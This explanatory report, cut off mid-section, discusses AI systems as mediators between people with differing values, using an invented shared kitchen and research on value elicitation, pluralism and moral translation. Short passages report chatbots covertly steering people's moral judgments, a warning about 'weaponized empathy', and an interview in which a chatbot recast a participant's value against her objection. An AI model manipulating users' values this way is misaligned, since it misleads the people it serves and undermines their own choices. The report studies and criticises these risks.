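# AI as a mediator between people with different values

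## What would an AI that mediates between people's values do?

An AI mediator is a system used to help people with different moral, religious or personal commitments live or work together. Researchers have built systems that draft statements for divided groups and propose terms to people in a dispute. Some philosophers and computer scientists ask whether such a system could also explain one person's moral reasons to another, or help people choose the rules they live by.

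In this report, a value is something a person considers worth caring about for its own sake and uses to judge choices, such as loyalty or freedom. A norm is a rule that requires, permits or forbids an action in stated circumstances. "No meat in the shared fridge" is a norm, and concern for animals may be the value behind it. A moral framework is a connected set of values, norms and reasons, such as a religious ethic or utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.

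The running example is an invented household of five people who share a kitchen. Amina keeps halal, the dietary rules of Islam, as a religious duty. Ben is vegan because he doesn't want animals to suffer. Clara doesn't want anyone's food policed. Dev wants costs shared equally. Eva wants to cook her family's dishes for guests, including some that contain pork. If Eva makes a pork stew in the common pot, Amina will not cook in it afterwards. If the common budget covers the pork, Ben will have helped pay for meat. Excusing Ben from his share would break Dev's equal split, and banning the stew would be the kind of policing Clara objects to.

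### Mediators, arbitrators, persuaders and delegates

A mediator is a third party who helps people reach their own agreement but, unlike an arbitrator, cannot impose a decision on them. If a landlord reads housemates' complaints and sets a cooking rota that they must follow, she is arbitrating. An AI system that produces the same rota is mediating only if the housemates can reject it, which depends more on how the system is used than on its software.

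A persuader has already chosen the position the listener should end up with. A mediator may also change people's minds, but it should not favour any of the outcomes that the parties could accept.

An AI delegate speaks or bargains for one person, whereas a mediator serves all sides. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that delegates could deal with each other by making commitments based on values, instead of disclosing their source code or a numerical ranking of outcomes. These values cover both the outcomes an agent cares about and the norms it will follow. The paper lists how to stop an agent from falsely claiming a principled commitment as an unsolved problem. A delegate might serve Ben by exaggerating his principles to win him a better deal, but a mediator that did so would fail the other four.

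### The three tasks

A mediator could look for norm compatibility, where everyone can follow their own rules without breaking anyone else's. In the kitchen, Eva could keep her own pot and pay for the pork herself, while all five split the cost of rice, oil and vegetables equally from the common budget. Amina, Ben, Dev and Eva can all accept that. Clara might not, since a rule about pots is still a rule about food, and the mediator would have to ask her whether it counts as policing.

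Moral translation means restating a reason from one moral framework so that someone who holds another can understand or assess it. To Ben, who thinks of food ethics in terms of suffering, "God forbids it" may sound like an arbitrary preference. A translator could point out that Ben refuses leftover meat that would otherwise be thrown away, even though refusing it helps no animal. He too treats some food as off limits, however convenient it would be to eat. Ben can follow this comparison without coming to believe in God.

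The remaining task is to support self-selected rules, meaning norms that a person considers and adopts for their own life. Ben may never have decided whether his veganism forbids only eating meat, or also paying for it or washing a pan it was fried in. A system could put these cases to him and show how each answer would affect the household, without telling him what a consistent vegan ought to do, since that would start to make the choice for him.

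A mediator needs more information than a typed complaint contains. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) sorts this information into content (the topic and the claims), culture (the group's goals, norms and expectations) and people (their experience, roles and relationships). The proposed mediator gathers and processes it, explains to the group where the discussion stands, and helps the group move on, with each cycle building on the last. The scheme is a hypothesis about online communities, but it applies easily to a shared kitchen. A system told only that Amina dislikes the stew has the content but lacks information about the culture, such as whether housemates usually announce their guests, and about the people, such as last month's quarrel between Amina and Eva.

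### Where the conflict comes from

Which task is worth attempting depends on why people disagree. Some disputes are about facts. Dev thinks a vegan shopping list would raise the bill, Ben thinks it would lower it, and a month of receipts would largely settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) notes that conflicts arising from ignorance are no evidence that there are several ultimate values. Facts still matter to the search for compatible norms, because two rules may conflict only if a stock cube contains pork fat. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a program that separates factual reasoning from moral evaluation and builds its arguments from moral reasons, each tied to a value with a weight. That separation would let a mediator check the stock cube's ingredients without judging whether halal matters.

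In other disputes, people have misunderstood each other. Eva takes Amina's refusal of the stew as contempt for her family. Clara hears "I won't pay for meat" as the start of a campaign against her sausages. Moral translation is most likely to work in conflicts like these, because nobody has to change their values.

People may also share values but weigh them differently. Dev and Clara both care about fairness and freedom, but Dev puts fairness first in decisions about money, while Clara puts freedom first in decisions about food. These differences can help a mediator, because each side can give way on what matters less to it. Negotiation researchers call the scope for both sides to gain in this way integrative potential. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports an experiment with disputes between buyers and sellers. AI mediators suggested a trade-off in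 an average of 38 per cent of their opportunities to send a message, compared with 7 per cent for human mediators. When integrative potential was high, sellers scored more points with an AI mediator than with a human one.

Points are easier to trade than convictions, though. Amina cannot exchange part of a religious duty for a better shelf in the fridge. The result applies to the parts of a conflict that people are willing to trade, and finding those parts requires asking each person which of their rules are firm. For this step, the search for compatible norms has to draw on the work on self-selected rules.

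The hardest conflicts are between values that can't be measured on a common scale. Ben's concern for animals and Amina's obedience to God may conflict in this way. If so, neither better information nor a patient explanation would give them a way to weigh one against the other.

### Isaiah Berlin on values that collide

The best-known account of such conflicts comes from Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), a philosopher and historian of ideas at Oxford. In an address that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988, Berlin described monism, an assumption he had found almost everywhere in Western thought. Monism holds that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. Berlin came to reject it after reading Machiavelli, who said that no state could be built on both the virtues of republican Rome and Christian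 humility, and who offered no higher standard for choosing between them.

Value pluralism, which Berlin defended, holds that there are several real values and that they cannot all be reduced to one. They can clash between cultures, between two people, or within one person who cares about both justice and mercy. Berlin's most quoted example is political: "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". He thought a world in which all good things fit together was incoherent as well as impossible to achieve, because values that never conflicted would not be the values we know.

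Berlin added that some values are also incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be weighed on a common scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin, it follows that there is no common unit for comparing values in the abstract and no general rule by which one always takes priority. If that is right, a mediator cannot find the answer by scoring the housemates' values and adding up the scores.

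Philosophers still disagree about whether incommensurability exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the usual argument for it, which starts from Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. So neither is better, and they are not equal either. Some critics reply that one career may well be better and we merely lack the knowledge to tell. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is a vague word like "bald", with borderline cases that no further facts would settle. Ruth Chang accepts the argument but thinks the careers are still comparable, through a fourth relation she calls being "on a par".

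The first reply would make the most difference to what a mediator does. If ignorance is the only problem, it makes sense to keep gathering information. On the other views, even all the facts may not determine a ranking, in which case the people concerned have to choose.

Berlin's moral pluralism is a claim about values, not about the variety of people who hold them, so Amina and Ben's disagreement does not prove it. A utilitarian could think that only well-being matters in the end and still want Amina to be able to eat in peace. Amina and Ben could also understand each other perfectly and still have no common measure for their values. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) separates this debate about values from an older one in the philosophy of science, where Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend used the word "incommensurability" about rival theories.

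Berlin rejected relativism, which he pictured as "I prefer coffee, you prefer champagne", with nothing more to say. He thought people can enter imaginatively into values they do not share, provided a human being could live by those values. He could not make sense of someone who worshipped wood simply because it was wood. The Stanford entry on Berlin fairly objects that someone who sees a preference for coffee as mere taste can still understand it perfectly well. Berlin may therefore have meant a more demanding kind of understanding, in which the listener also feels some pull from the other person's value. The same ambiguity applies to moral translation. Getting Ben to feel that religious duty has some claim on him would be a much larger achievement than getting him to see why Amina refuses the pot, and a mediator that aimed to do so would be close to persuasion.

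Berlin still thought compromise was possible. He said that collisions between values "can be softened" and that claims can be balanced in particular cases, though never once and for all. A mediator can therefore do a lot by working with compatible norms and helping people see what they will give up by making a choice.

### Two inventories of values, and two kinds of model

To describe what people value, experiments often use two inventories from psychology. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues developed, sorts moral concerns into intuitive "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with liberty as a later candidate. A questionnaire asks people how relevant each concern is when they judge right and wrong. In 2009 Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five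 more evenly. The housemates fit the list almost too neatly, with Ben under care, Dev under fairness, Eva under loyalty, Clara under liberty, and Amina under purity and authority, though Amina might answer that neither label captures what it is to obey God.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values covers more than morality. Its ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz (2022) distinguishes them by the goal behind each and thinks they are probably universal because they help people meet their biological needs, coordinate with others and keep their groups alive. The values form a circle in which neighbours tend to go together and opposites tend to conflict. i2Insights' *Understanding values* (2022) explains that power and achievement, which stand for pursuing one's own interests, lie opposite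 universalism and benevolence, which stand for concern for others. Self-direction and stimulation, the values of independence and novelty, lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. We would therefore expect friction between Amina's tradition and Clara's self-direction, but we cannot tell from the circle whose rule about the pot should give way.

The systems in these experiments are mostly built on language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. A reward model is a program that predicts, as a number, how much people would like a text. Developers train it on people's judgments, often by asking them which of two answers they prefer. In a mediator, the language model could write ten versions of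 a kitchen agreement, and a reward model could estimate how each housemate would rate them. The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for groups to endorse, combines the two models in this way. Each number is a prediction of approval, not a measure of a value's worth. Adding Amina's number to Ben's and choosing the version with the highest total would bring back the common measure that Berlin denied. A system can avoid this by using only the order in which each person ranks the versions.

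### Agreement or coexistence

A mediator also needs an aim. It could work towards agreement, on the theory that people who talk long enough and well enough will come to share a view. Or it could treat the difference as permanent and work towards lasting coexistence.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue for coexistence in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents would converge on a single ethics under ideal conditions. They think this axiom underlies much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which can be dropped and still leave a consistent system. Their reasons for dropping it are practical: deep disagreements do not seem to go away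 with education, information or time to think, and trying to impose one set of values as correct risks coercing everyone whose outlook does not fit. In their account, courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold societies together.

Leibo and colleagues accept that better information and argument may resolve some disagreements, and they reserve coexistence for clashes between incompatible value systems. A mediator that followed this division could seek agreement about Dev's receipts and a workable arrangement about the pot. But Leibo and colleagues also doubt that fact and opinion can be cleanly separated, because standards of evidence are norms too and vary between communities. For example, Ben might ask a laboratory whether the gelatine in a packet of sweets is halal, while Amina might ask a religious scholar.

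The evidence for permanent disagreement is weaker than it looks, since it comes from actual people and the axiom is about ideal conditions that nobody has observed. When Leibo and colleagues posted a version of the essay on an online forum, one reader objected that alignment researchers do not expect everyone's values to converge, and want AI to act only where human values already cohere. The reply was that somebody has to judge where values cohere, and will do so from inside one culture. Another reader could not accept a patchwork that compromises with communities whose customs include atrocities. The essay does leave room for condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, under principles that protect coexistence itself. Berlin saw no justification for compromise on slavery or torture for pleasure.

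The housemates can probably leave the philosophical question open. They have to eat tonight, and an arrangement that lets all five keep their rules is worth having whether or not they would eventually agree. But the choice of goal affects how we judge the mediator. Ben's softening towards meat is progress if the goal is agreement, but if the goal is coexistence it has no value in itself and might even be a warning sign. Coexistence as Leibo and colleagues describe it also has a weakness, because they accept that stability can rest on coercion, self-interest or inertia as well as on a fair process. If Amina stopped complaining and ate in her room, a mediator that watched only for quarrels would count the peaceful kitchen as a success.

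## How can an AI find out what a person values?

Amina and Ben both tell the mediator that they want no pork stew in the kitchen. They have expressed the same preference (a ranking of one option above another) but for different reasons, so they will respond differently to Eva's next offer. If she makes the stew with halal lamb, Amina can eat it, but Ben is no happier than before. If she makes it with soya and rice wine, Ben can eat it, but Amina can't because halal rules forbid alcohol.

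One value can also lead to different demands. Ben's concern for animals makes him a vegan, but someone else with the same concern might buy meat from a farm that treats its pigs well. Clara's love of freedom makes her defend Eva's stew, and it could also make her defend Amina's wish for a shelf of her own. A mediator that knows only the demands can propose a compromise between them, but it needs to know the reasons behind them to suggest something nobody has asked for yet.

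Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions the common assumption in AI development that preferences are values in concrete form. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships. The ranking looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from other people's pressure. The paper also points out that a system could ask about endless pairs of options, and that choosing a useful few already requires some idea of what people might value. For example, a system would need to know something about halal to think of asking Amina about rice wine.

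### Questionnaires, past behaviour and interviews

A questionnaire is the easiest way to learn about more than single preferences. Schwartz's 57-item version has three questions for each of 19 values, a finer division of the ten described earlier. Everyone answers the same questions, so their scores are easy to compare. But the mediator would learn very little about Amina's pot from a high score for tradition.

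A system could instead infer values from what people have already said and done. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people exchange messages with a chatbot for a month. A language model then used the conversations to predict each person's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. The predictions matched people's actual answers moderately well, but the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. In the shared kitchen example, these errors would make Amina look more like Clara than she is.

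Participants also complained that the system read too much into things they had happened to mention, missed cultural nuance and relied on stereotypes. Even so, 13 of the 20 were convinced after a two-hour interview about the results that AI can understand human values. Their trust doesn't prove that the system was accurate. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them.

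Everyday behaviour is hard to interpret because it has many causes. Dev may eat lentils every night because he is short of money. Researchers can avoid this problem by staging the choices. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), participants played a role-playing game about privacy and, a few days later, answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a café flyer to get half off their next purchase. The researchers compared these answers with a language model's predictions. Checking a profile against people's later answers is a stricter test than asking them whether they like the profile, though a choice in a game has no real consequences for the player.

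An interviewer can ask Dev about the lentils, but the questions may shape his answers. A chatbot that interviews thousands of people could push all their answers in the same direction.

### From an interview to a values card

The most fully worked-out method of this kind is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute present in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They designed it to collect the public's values in a form that could guide a language model such as ChatGPT. They did not design it to settle disputes between housemates, but a mediator could borrow much of the procedure.

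One approach starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. When you pick a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you might check that it is open and look for somewhere quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something you care about for its own sake.

Klingefjord and colleagues call the things a person looks for when choosing "attentional policies". They count only the policies that the person considers part of living well, and they define a value as a set of these that people often use together in one kind of situation. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, so "honesty" covers several values. One person qualifies claims to fit the evidence, another watches for ways the listener might misunderstand, and a third tries to speak in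 a way that feels true to themselves.

In the trial, each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl asks for advice about having an abortion; in another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework; and in the third, someone asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

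People tend to answer with a slogan or a rule, so the chatbot can ask what they pay attention to when making similar choices, or what good thing the rule is there to make possible. If that fails, it can ask for a story from the person's life or about somebody they admire. It then checks that the answers aren't merely means to some other end, and the system writes a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a list of attentional policies. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

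If a chatbot asked Ben and Amina how they decide what to cook and eat at home, their cards might look like these two invented examples.

Ben: *No harm on my plate*

Feed myself and my friends without taking part in the suffering of animals.

- SIGNS that an animal suffered to produce this food
- MOMENTS when my money would pay for that suffering, even if I don't eat the result
- DISHES good enough that my friends don't miss the meat
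- CHANCES to eat with people who disagree with me

Amina: *Faithful at home*

Keep what I eat within what God permits, in my own kitchen as much as anywhere.

- INGREDIENTS and pots that God's law allows me to use
- DOUBTS about a dish that I should settle before I eat
- GRATITUDE that turns an ordinary meal into a way of remembering God
- WAYS to welcome guests without setting my duty aside

The cards show why lamb would satisfy one of them and soya the other. They also show that both want to eat with other people, which neither mentioned when objecting to the stew. So a mediator could suggest a weekly meal that is both vegan and halal.

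The format suits Ben better than Amina, because he judges each dish, while she may never consider pork an option. Asking her what good her rule makes possible is also awkward, because the question only makes sense if the rule serves some further purpose. If she says "cleanliness" just to give an answer, someone reading the card may conclude that scrubbing the pot solves the problem. A mediator would do better to record her rule separately, as a norm, and let her say that it is firm.

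### Which value is wiser?

In Moral Graph Elicitation, people compare values once they have their cards. In this method, one value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance the old one against something else that matters.

Few people could apply this definition without help, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about imaginary people who had moved from one value to another. In one, the narrator used to rely on discipline and often felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading, and the narrator concluded that curiosity was a better way to get the same sense of achievement. Each participant read three such stories and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the character had become wiser.

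When a majority agreed, the system drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and labelled it with the context, in this case "when motivation is an issue". The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. The researchers found the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. If one person judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, the first judgment also counts in favour of D, which a simple vote count would miss.

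The graph does not rank every pair of values. Participants placed curiosity above discipline, but they did not place curiosity above or below a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues would call a move between those two a shift in focus, because the person has decided that something else matters rather than corrected a mistake. Moving from Ben's card to Amina's would surely be a shift of this kind, so the graph leaves room for the conflicts Berlin described.

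Such conflicts were rare in the trial, where the researchers left out a recommendation in about 4 per cent of cases. The choice of questions probably helped keep them rare. People who disagree about whether abortion is wrong can still agree that ChatGPT should help the girl find a mentor, because that advice postpones the disagreement. Five people who share a pot can't postpone a disagreement as easily.

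### What the trial found

The 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, and they took a median of 15 minutes. Their answers produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. The arrows ran in a circle in only one small group. "Informed Autonomy" was the value card most often produced by women who said they had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank order as more people's judgments came in, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can give expertise more weight without anyone appointing experts, although the evidence comes from one value and one question.

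About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a platform where users vote on each other's short statements. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question they considered relevant. But the two groups had very different experiences, and some of the gap may exist because people enjoyed having a chatbot ask about their lives for a quarter of an hour.

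The paper describes its best-known result, a figure of 89 per cent, in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, the figure is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning one ahead of their own. Edelman used the stronger version when he said on the podcast of RadicalxChange, a foundation, that about 90 per cent thought somebody else's value was wiser than theirs. The weaker version is safer to rely on, since people can call a result fair without agreeing with it, as the loser of an election might.

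The comparisons also depend heavily on the stories, which GPT-4 wrote to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and they hope to use accounts of real changes instead. A useful test would be to reverse the change in each story. If participants were just as likely to see a gain in wisdom when someone drifted from hobby to hobby until she learned the discipline to finish things, the comparisons would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than wisdom.

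The cards are more useful to a household than the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues ruled out bargaining because it requires people to tell each other which trade-offs they would accept. This is unworkable in a large population, but a household of five can do it in conversation.

### Thick models of value

OpenAI funded the trial, which took place in 2023, and the Meaning Alignment Institute announced the first results that October in *OpenAI x DFT*. The group has since moved towards larger institutions. On the podcast, Edelman described a language model that shows, on cards in the margin, the values guiding its replies. He also described a plan to ask San Francisco residents how the city should treat homeless people in particular situations. In a June 2025 post, the institute outlined AI "market intermediaries". *Full-Stack Alignment* explains that these would bargain for large groups of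 consumers and pay companies according to how much the companies improved people's lives.

The December 2025 paper, whose many authors include Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord, places values cards in a wider family called "thick models of value". A thick model sets out what counts as a value and how values relate to each other, but people decide which ones to hold. The paper compares this to grammar, which constrains how we build a sentence but not what we say. It contrasts thick models with preference rankings, which leave out reasons, and with plain text, which allows anything. For example, a system told only to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam or refuse, and either would fit the instruction.

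*Full-Stack Alignment* describes several ways to add structure. A system can limit what values may be about, as the cards do when they exclude means to an end. It can require a connection to real life, so that a norm counts only if a community follows it. It can also check whether a value remains useful from many people's points of view, or whether a new value improves on the one it replaces. In the kitchen, the second approach would help Amina most. Halal is a practice that a community follows, with its own standards and authorities, so a mediator could record it that way without asking what it is for.

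The grammar may not be neutral. A model that counts only what contributes to living well favours some moral frameworks, and it may misrepresent the values of a person who thinks duty matters most when it makes life worse. To allow for this, the paper includes norms as well as values and accepts several theories of both. It also acknowledges that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

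### Does the interview discover a value or help to create it?

Edelman said on the podcast that the chatbot should help people discover what matters to them and "not feed the witness". One interview, which Klingefjord and colleagues print in full, shows how hard that is. The participant began by calling abortion murder. The chatbot asked about her life, and she recalled a time when she thought she was pregnant, how scared she had been, and how her faith had matured since. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", said ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

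She accepted the card on condition that the user was a Christian. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card was personal and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone, which was odd because the study was collecting values for a shared model. She refused again. After more reassurance she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

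Her conviction that Christianity is true had become a general respect for religious observance. She had explicitly rejected that description, which is much easier to reconcile with other people's values. If a mediator did the same to Amina's values, the household might reach an agreement she had never really accepted.

Some participants may never have seen a card based on their own words, because the system first searched for an existing card that seemed to express the same value and, if it found one, showed them that card instead. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95 per cent of users felt well represented by the merged version. Merging makes sense for counting how many people share a value, but a mediator for five housemates does not need it and can let Amina and Ben write their own cards before the chatbot offers any wording.

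Even in a careful interview, people will form some of their views as they answer. When the chatbot asks Ben about washing a bacon pan, he has to make up his mind, so his answer is partly a product of the conversation. A friend's question would have the same effect, and that is fine if Ben would have given much the same answer to a differently worded question.

People cannot easily tell whether an AI's questions about their values are open or leading. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) began by restating the facts and asking people for the reasons behind their moral ratings. It then steered them towards a small change in those ratings, under instructions never to tell them openly to make it. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes a related problem in long conversations, where it becomes difficult to separate what users wanted from what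 they merely accepted when the model suggested it.

Asking people whether they like their card cannot show whether it describes their own values, because a skilfully planted value would also feel like their own. A better check would be to interview Ben twice, some weeks apart and with different wording, and compare the cards. The mediator could also use his card to predict what he would do in a new case, such as whether he would cook with a friend's leftover butter, and then ask him.

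### What if values are unstable?

If Ben's two cards differed, the chatbot might not be the cause. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) argue that people don't have a fixed set of values for a system to record. They criticize a proposal by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for an artificial moral adviser, a program that would tell its users what to do based on principles they had given it.

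Part of the objection is that values change gradually, and sometimes suddenly, as when people watched the video of George Floyd's murder. Users may not notice the change until they have acted on outdated advice. Liu and colleagues also argue that there is no moment at which a person could enter their true values. In the psychological research they draw on, judgments come from two systems in the brain, one that attaches value directly to actions and one that predicts their consequences. The influence of each varies with experience, time, incentives and the difficulty of the task, so the same person can give different answers to essentially the same question. On this view, people construct their values as they need them, and an adviser has only "a transient and noisy snapshot".

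Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that an adviser should help us overcome our inconsistency. Liu and colleagues answer that the flexibility is useful, because people have to respond to situations that no fixed list of principles covers. They add an existentialist argument that if we create our principles by acting, nobody can state them in advance.

However, Yun and colleagues chose Schwartz's values as their benchmark partly because earlier research found that such values stay relatively stable through a person's life. Broad values can be stable while the way a person applies them changes. Amina may care about tradition for fifty years and still change her mind about whether a thorough wash makes a pot usable again. A mediator mostly needs to know how people apply their values, which is the part that may change.

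Moral Graph Elicitation partly answers the objection, because each arrow applies only in a stated context and the method is designed on the assumption that people's values improve as they learn. Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging because it would cut off that learning. But a card records a person's values only at the time it was written, and recording the context doesn't keep it accurate if the person later changes.

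*Full-Stack Alignment* instead proposes separating changes that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. In Edelman's example, which follows Taylor, a parent who used to think only about her children's happiness in the moment comes to consider their long-term happiness as well. Her new value corrects an oversight in the old one without dropping anything. The test works well for cases like hers, but it is less helpful if Ben starts eating fish after a year with Eva's cooking, because he might call that growth while another vegan would call it giving in. The paper lists as an open question how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation.

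The objection is less serious for a mediator than for an adviser, because a mediator can propose terms and let Ben refuse them. An adviser that tells Ben what his principles require must have those principles right. People also make promises because their wishes may change. If Ben agrees to share the cost of rice and oil until the summer, the agreement can hold even if his views about animals waver in April. The mediator should date each card, ask again when something important happens, and set a time to review every agreement.

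## Can a reason from one moral framework be put in the terms of another?

Suppose the mediator has recorded in the interviews why Amina wants separate pans: God forbids pork, and a pan that has held pork is *najis*, or ritually impure. Ben doesn't see why she can't wash the frying pan like everyone else. The mediator could answer him in at least three ways, and people call all of them translation.

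### Explaining, reframing and finding common terms

The mediator could explain the reason as Amina understands it. Ben would learn that she believes she owes God obedience, that impurity has little to do with germs, and that some schools of Islamic law require seven washings, one of them with earth, for a pan that has touched pork. This explanation preserves where the rule comes from and how firm it is. Ben could also apply it to new cases and see, for instance, that a hotter dishwasher won't help. But he could understand this and still have no reason of his own to keep the pans apart, except that it matters to Amina.

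Alternatively, the mediator could look for a reason Ben already has. He doesn't want to fry tofu in bacon fat, so separate pans would suit him too. This is moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to the audience's values instead of the speaker's. It leaves out Amina's reason. It also changes the conclusion slightly, because Ben's reason would keep all meat out of the clean pan, including the halal lamb that Amina wants to cook in it. And if Ben stopped being a vegan, he would probably no longer support the rule.

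The mediator could also restate both sides in shared terms by saying that everyone has some food they can't accept in their pan, so everyone should have a pan they can trust. Amina and Ben could both say this sincerely, and it treats them as equals. But it leaves out God and the animals, and without them there is no way to tell a religious duty from a strong dislike. If Dev couldn't stand mushrooms, he could claim a pan on the same grounds.

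An explanation helps most when Ben thinks Amina is just being fussy, and common terms help when the household has to write the rule down. Reframing may be the quickest way to get Ben to agree, but it is also the riskiest for a mediator because it works just as well for someone who only wants to win.

### Are some reasons untranslatable?

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that some reasons have no equivalent outside the tradition they come from. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that people reason about justice from within traditions, each with its own standards for what counts as a good reason. On this view, *najis* gets its meaning from a whole body of law, prayer and daily practice, and translating it as either "dirty" or "contaminated" would mislead Ben. To understand such a word, an outsider has to learn the tradition's language much as a child would, by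 taking part in its life, until it becomes a "second first language". Only someone who speaks both languages like this can recognize what can be said in one but not the other.

MacIntyre rejected relativism. He thought a tradition could fail by its own standards, and that its followers might then recognise that a rival tradition explained the failure better than they could. So people can assess reasons across traditions, but only after a lot of learning.

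Donald Davidson's essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) argues against the more extreme idea that two groups could think in ways that neither could understand of the other. If we could translate nothing that a group said, Davidson argued, we would have no grounds for thinking they were speaking a language at all. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they are right about most things before we can identify where they disagree with us. In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a "yawl", which is a similar boat. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently from you.

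Ben can do the same with Amina's claim that a scrubbed pan is still dirty. They agree about what was in the pan and whether any grease is left, so by "dirty" she probably means something other than greasy.

Davidson's argument rules out a total failure of translation, but MacIntyre's requires only a partial failure, which Davidson accepted could happen. If both are right, a mediator can always begin to explain the reason to Ben, but it may do better to teach him the word *najis* than to look for an English equivalent. English speakers borrowed "halal" instead of translating it.

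A language model has read a great deal of both Islamic law and animal ethics, but it knows their practices only from text, whereas MacIntyre's bilingual speaker has also lived by them. The model can still write fluently from opposing positions. *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024) reports that all eight models tested could explain both criticisms and defences of sexist language from various moral perspectives, and that human and automatic evaluation found the texts comprehensible and relevant. But a comprehensible and relevant explanation can still strike the people who hold the view as a caricature. The greater danger for Ben is that a fluent paraphrase gives him no sign that anything is missing.

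### Does a shared rule need shared reasons?

Jürgen Habermas approached translation as a problem for democracies with both religious and secular citizens. In "Religion in the Public Sphere" (2006), he argued that citizens may use religious language in everyday public debate, but that parliaments, courts and officials should justify laws in language accessible to everyone. Someone therefore has to translate religious reasons into that language, and Habermas thought secular citizens should share the work and accept that they might learn something from religious contributions. One of his examples of a successful translation is from the idea that God made human beings in his own image to the idea that all people have equal dignity. He also acknowledged that something was lost when the religious concept of sin was translated into the secular concept of guilt.

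By analogy, Amina could say "God forbids it" over dinner, but a rule on the fridge door that binds all five housemates would need a reason that Clara and Eva can assess too. This requirement is harder on Amina than on Ben, because he can give his concern about suffering unchanged, while she has to leave out the part of her reason that matters most to her.

John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, from *Political Liberalism* (1993), suggests that she may not need to translate anyone's reasons. In such a consensus, people with different religious and philosophical outlooks support the same political principles for their own reasons. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which lasts only as long as neither side is strong enough to break it. He was writing about the basic principles of a society, but a rule about pans can work in a similar way. Amina supports it out of obedience to God,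 Ben out of concern for animals, and Clara because it lets each person decide about their own food.

However, people who agree on a rule for different reasons may disagree about what it covers. If the household buys a dishwasher, Ben may be happy to wash his pan with Eva's as long as it comes out clean, while Amina may object to washing the two together. The rule doesn't mention dishwashers, so they have to return to their reasons, and it would help if they already understood each other's. A mediator could accept an overlapping agreement today and still explain each person's reasons to the others, to prepare them for cases that nobody has thought of.

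### Does moral reframing work?

Psychologists have studied reframing closely. Its success is relatively easy to measure, because researchers can check whether readers move towards the conclusion. Voelkel and Feinberg, in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (2018), tested it on voters before the 2016 American presidential election. In their first experiment, 397 people read a short message against Donald Trump. One version appealed to loyalty by accusing him of dodging the draft during the Vietnam War, and the other appealed to fairness by accusing him of discriminating against Muslims.

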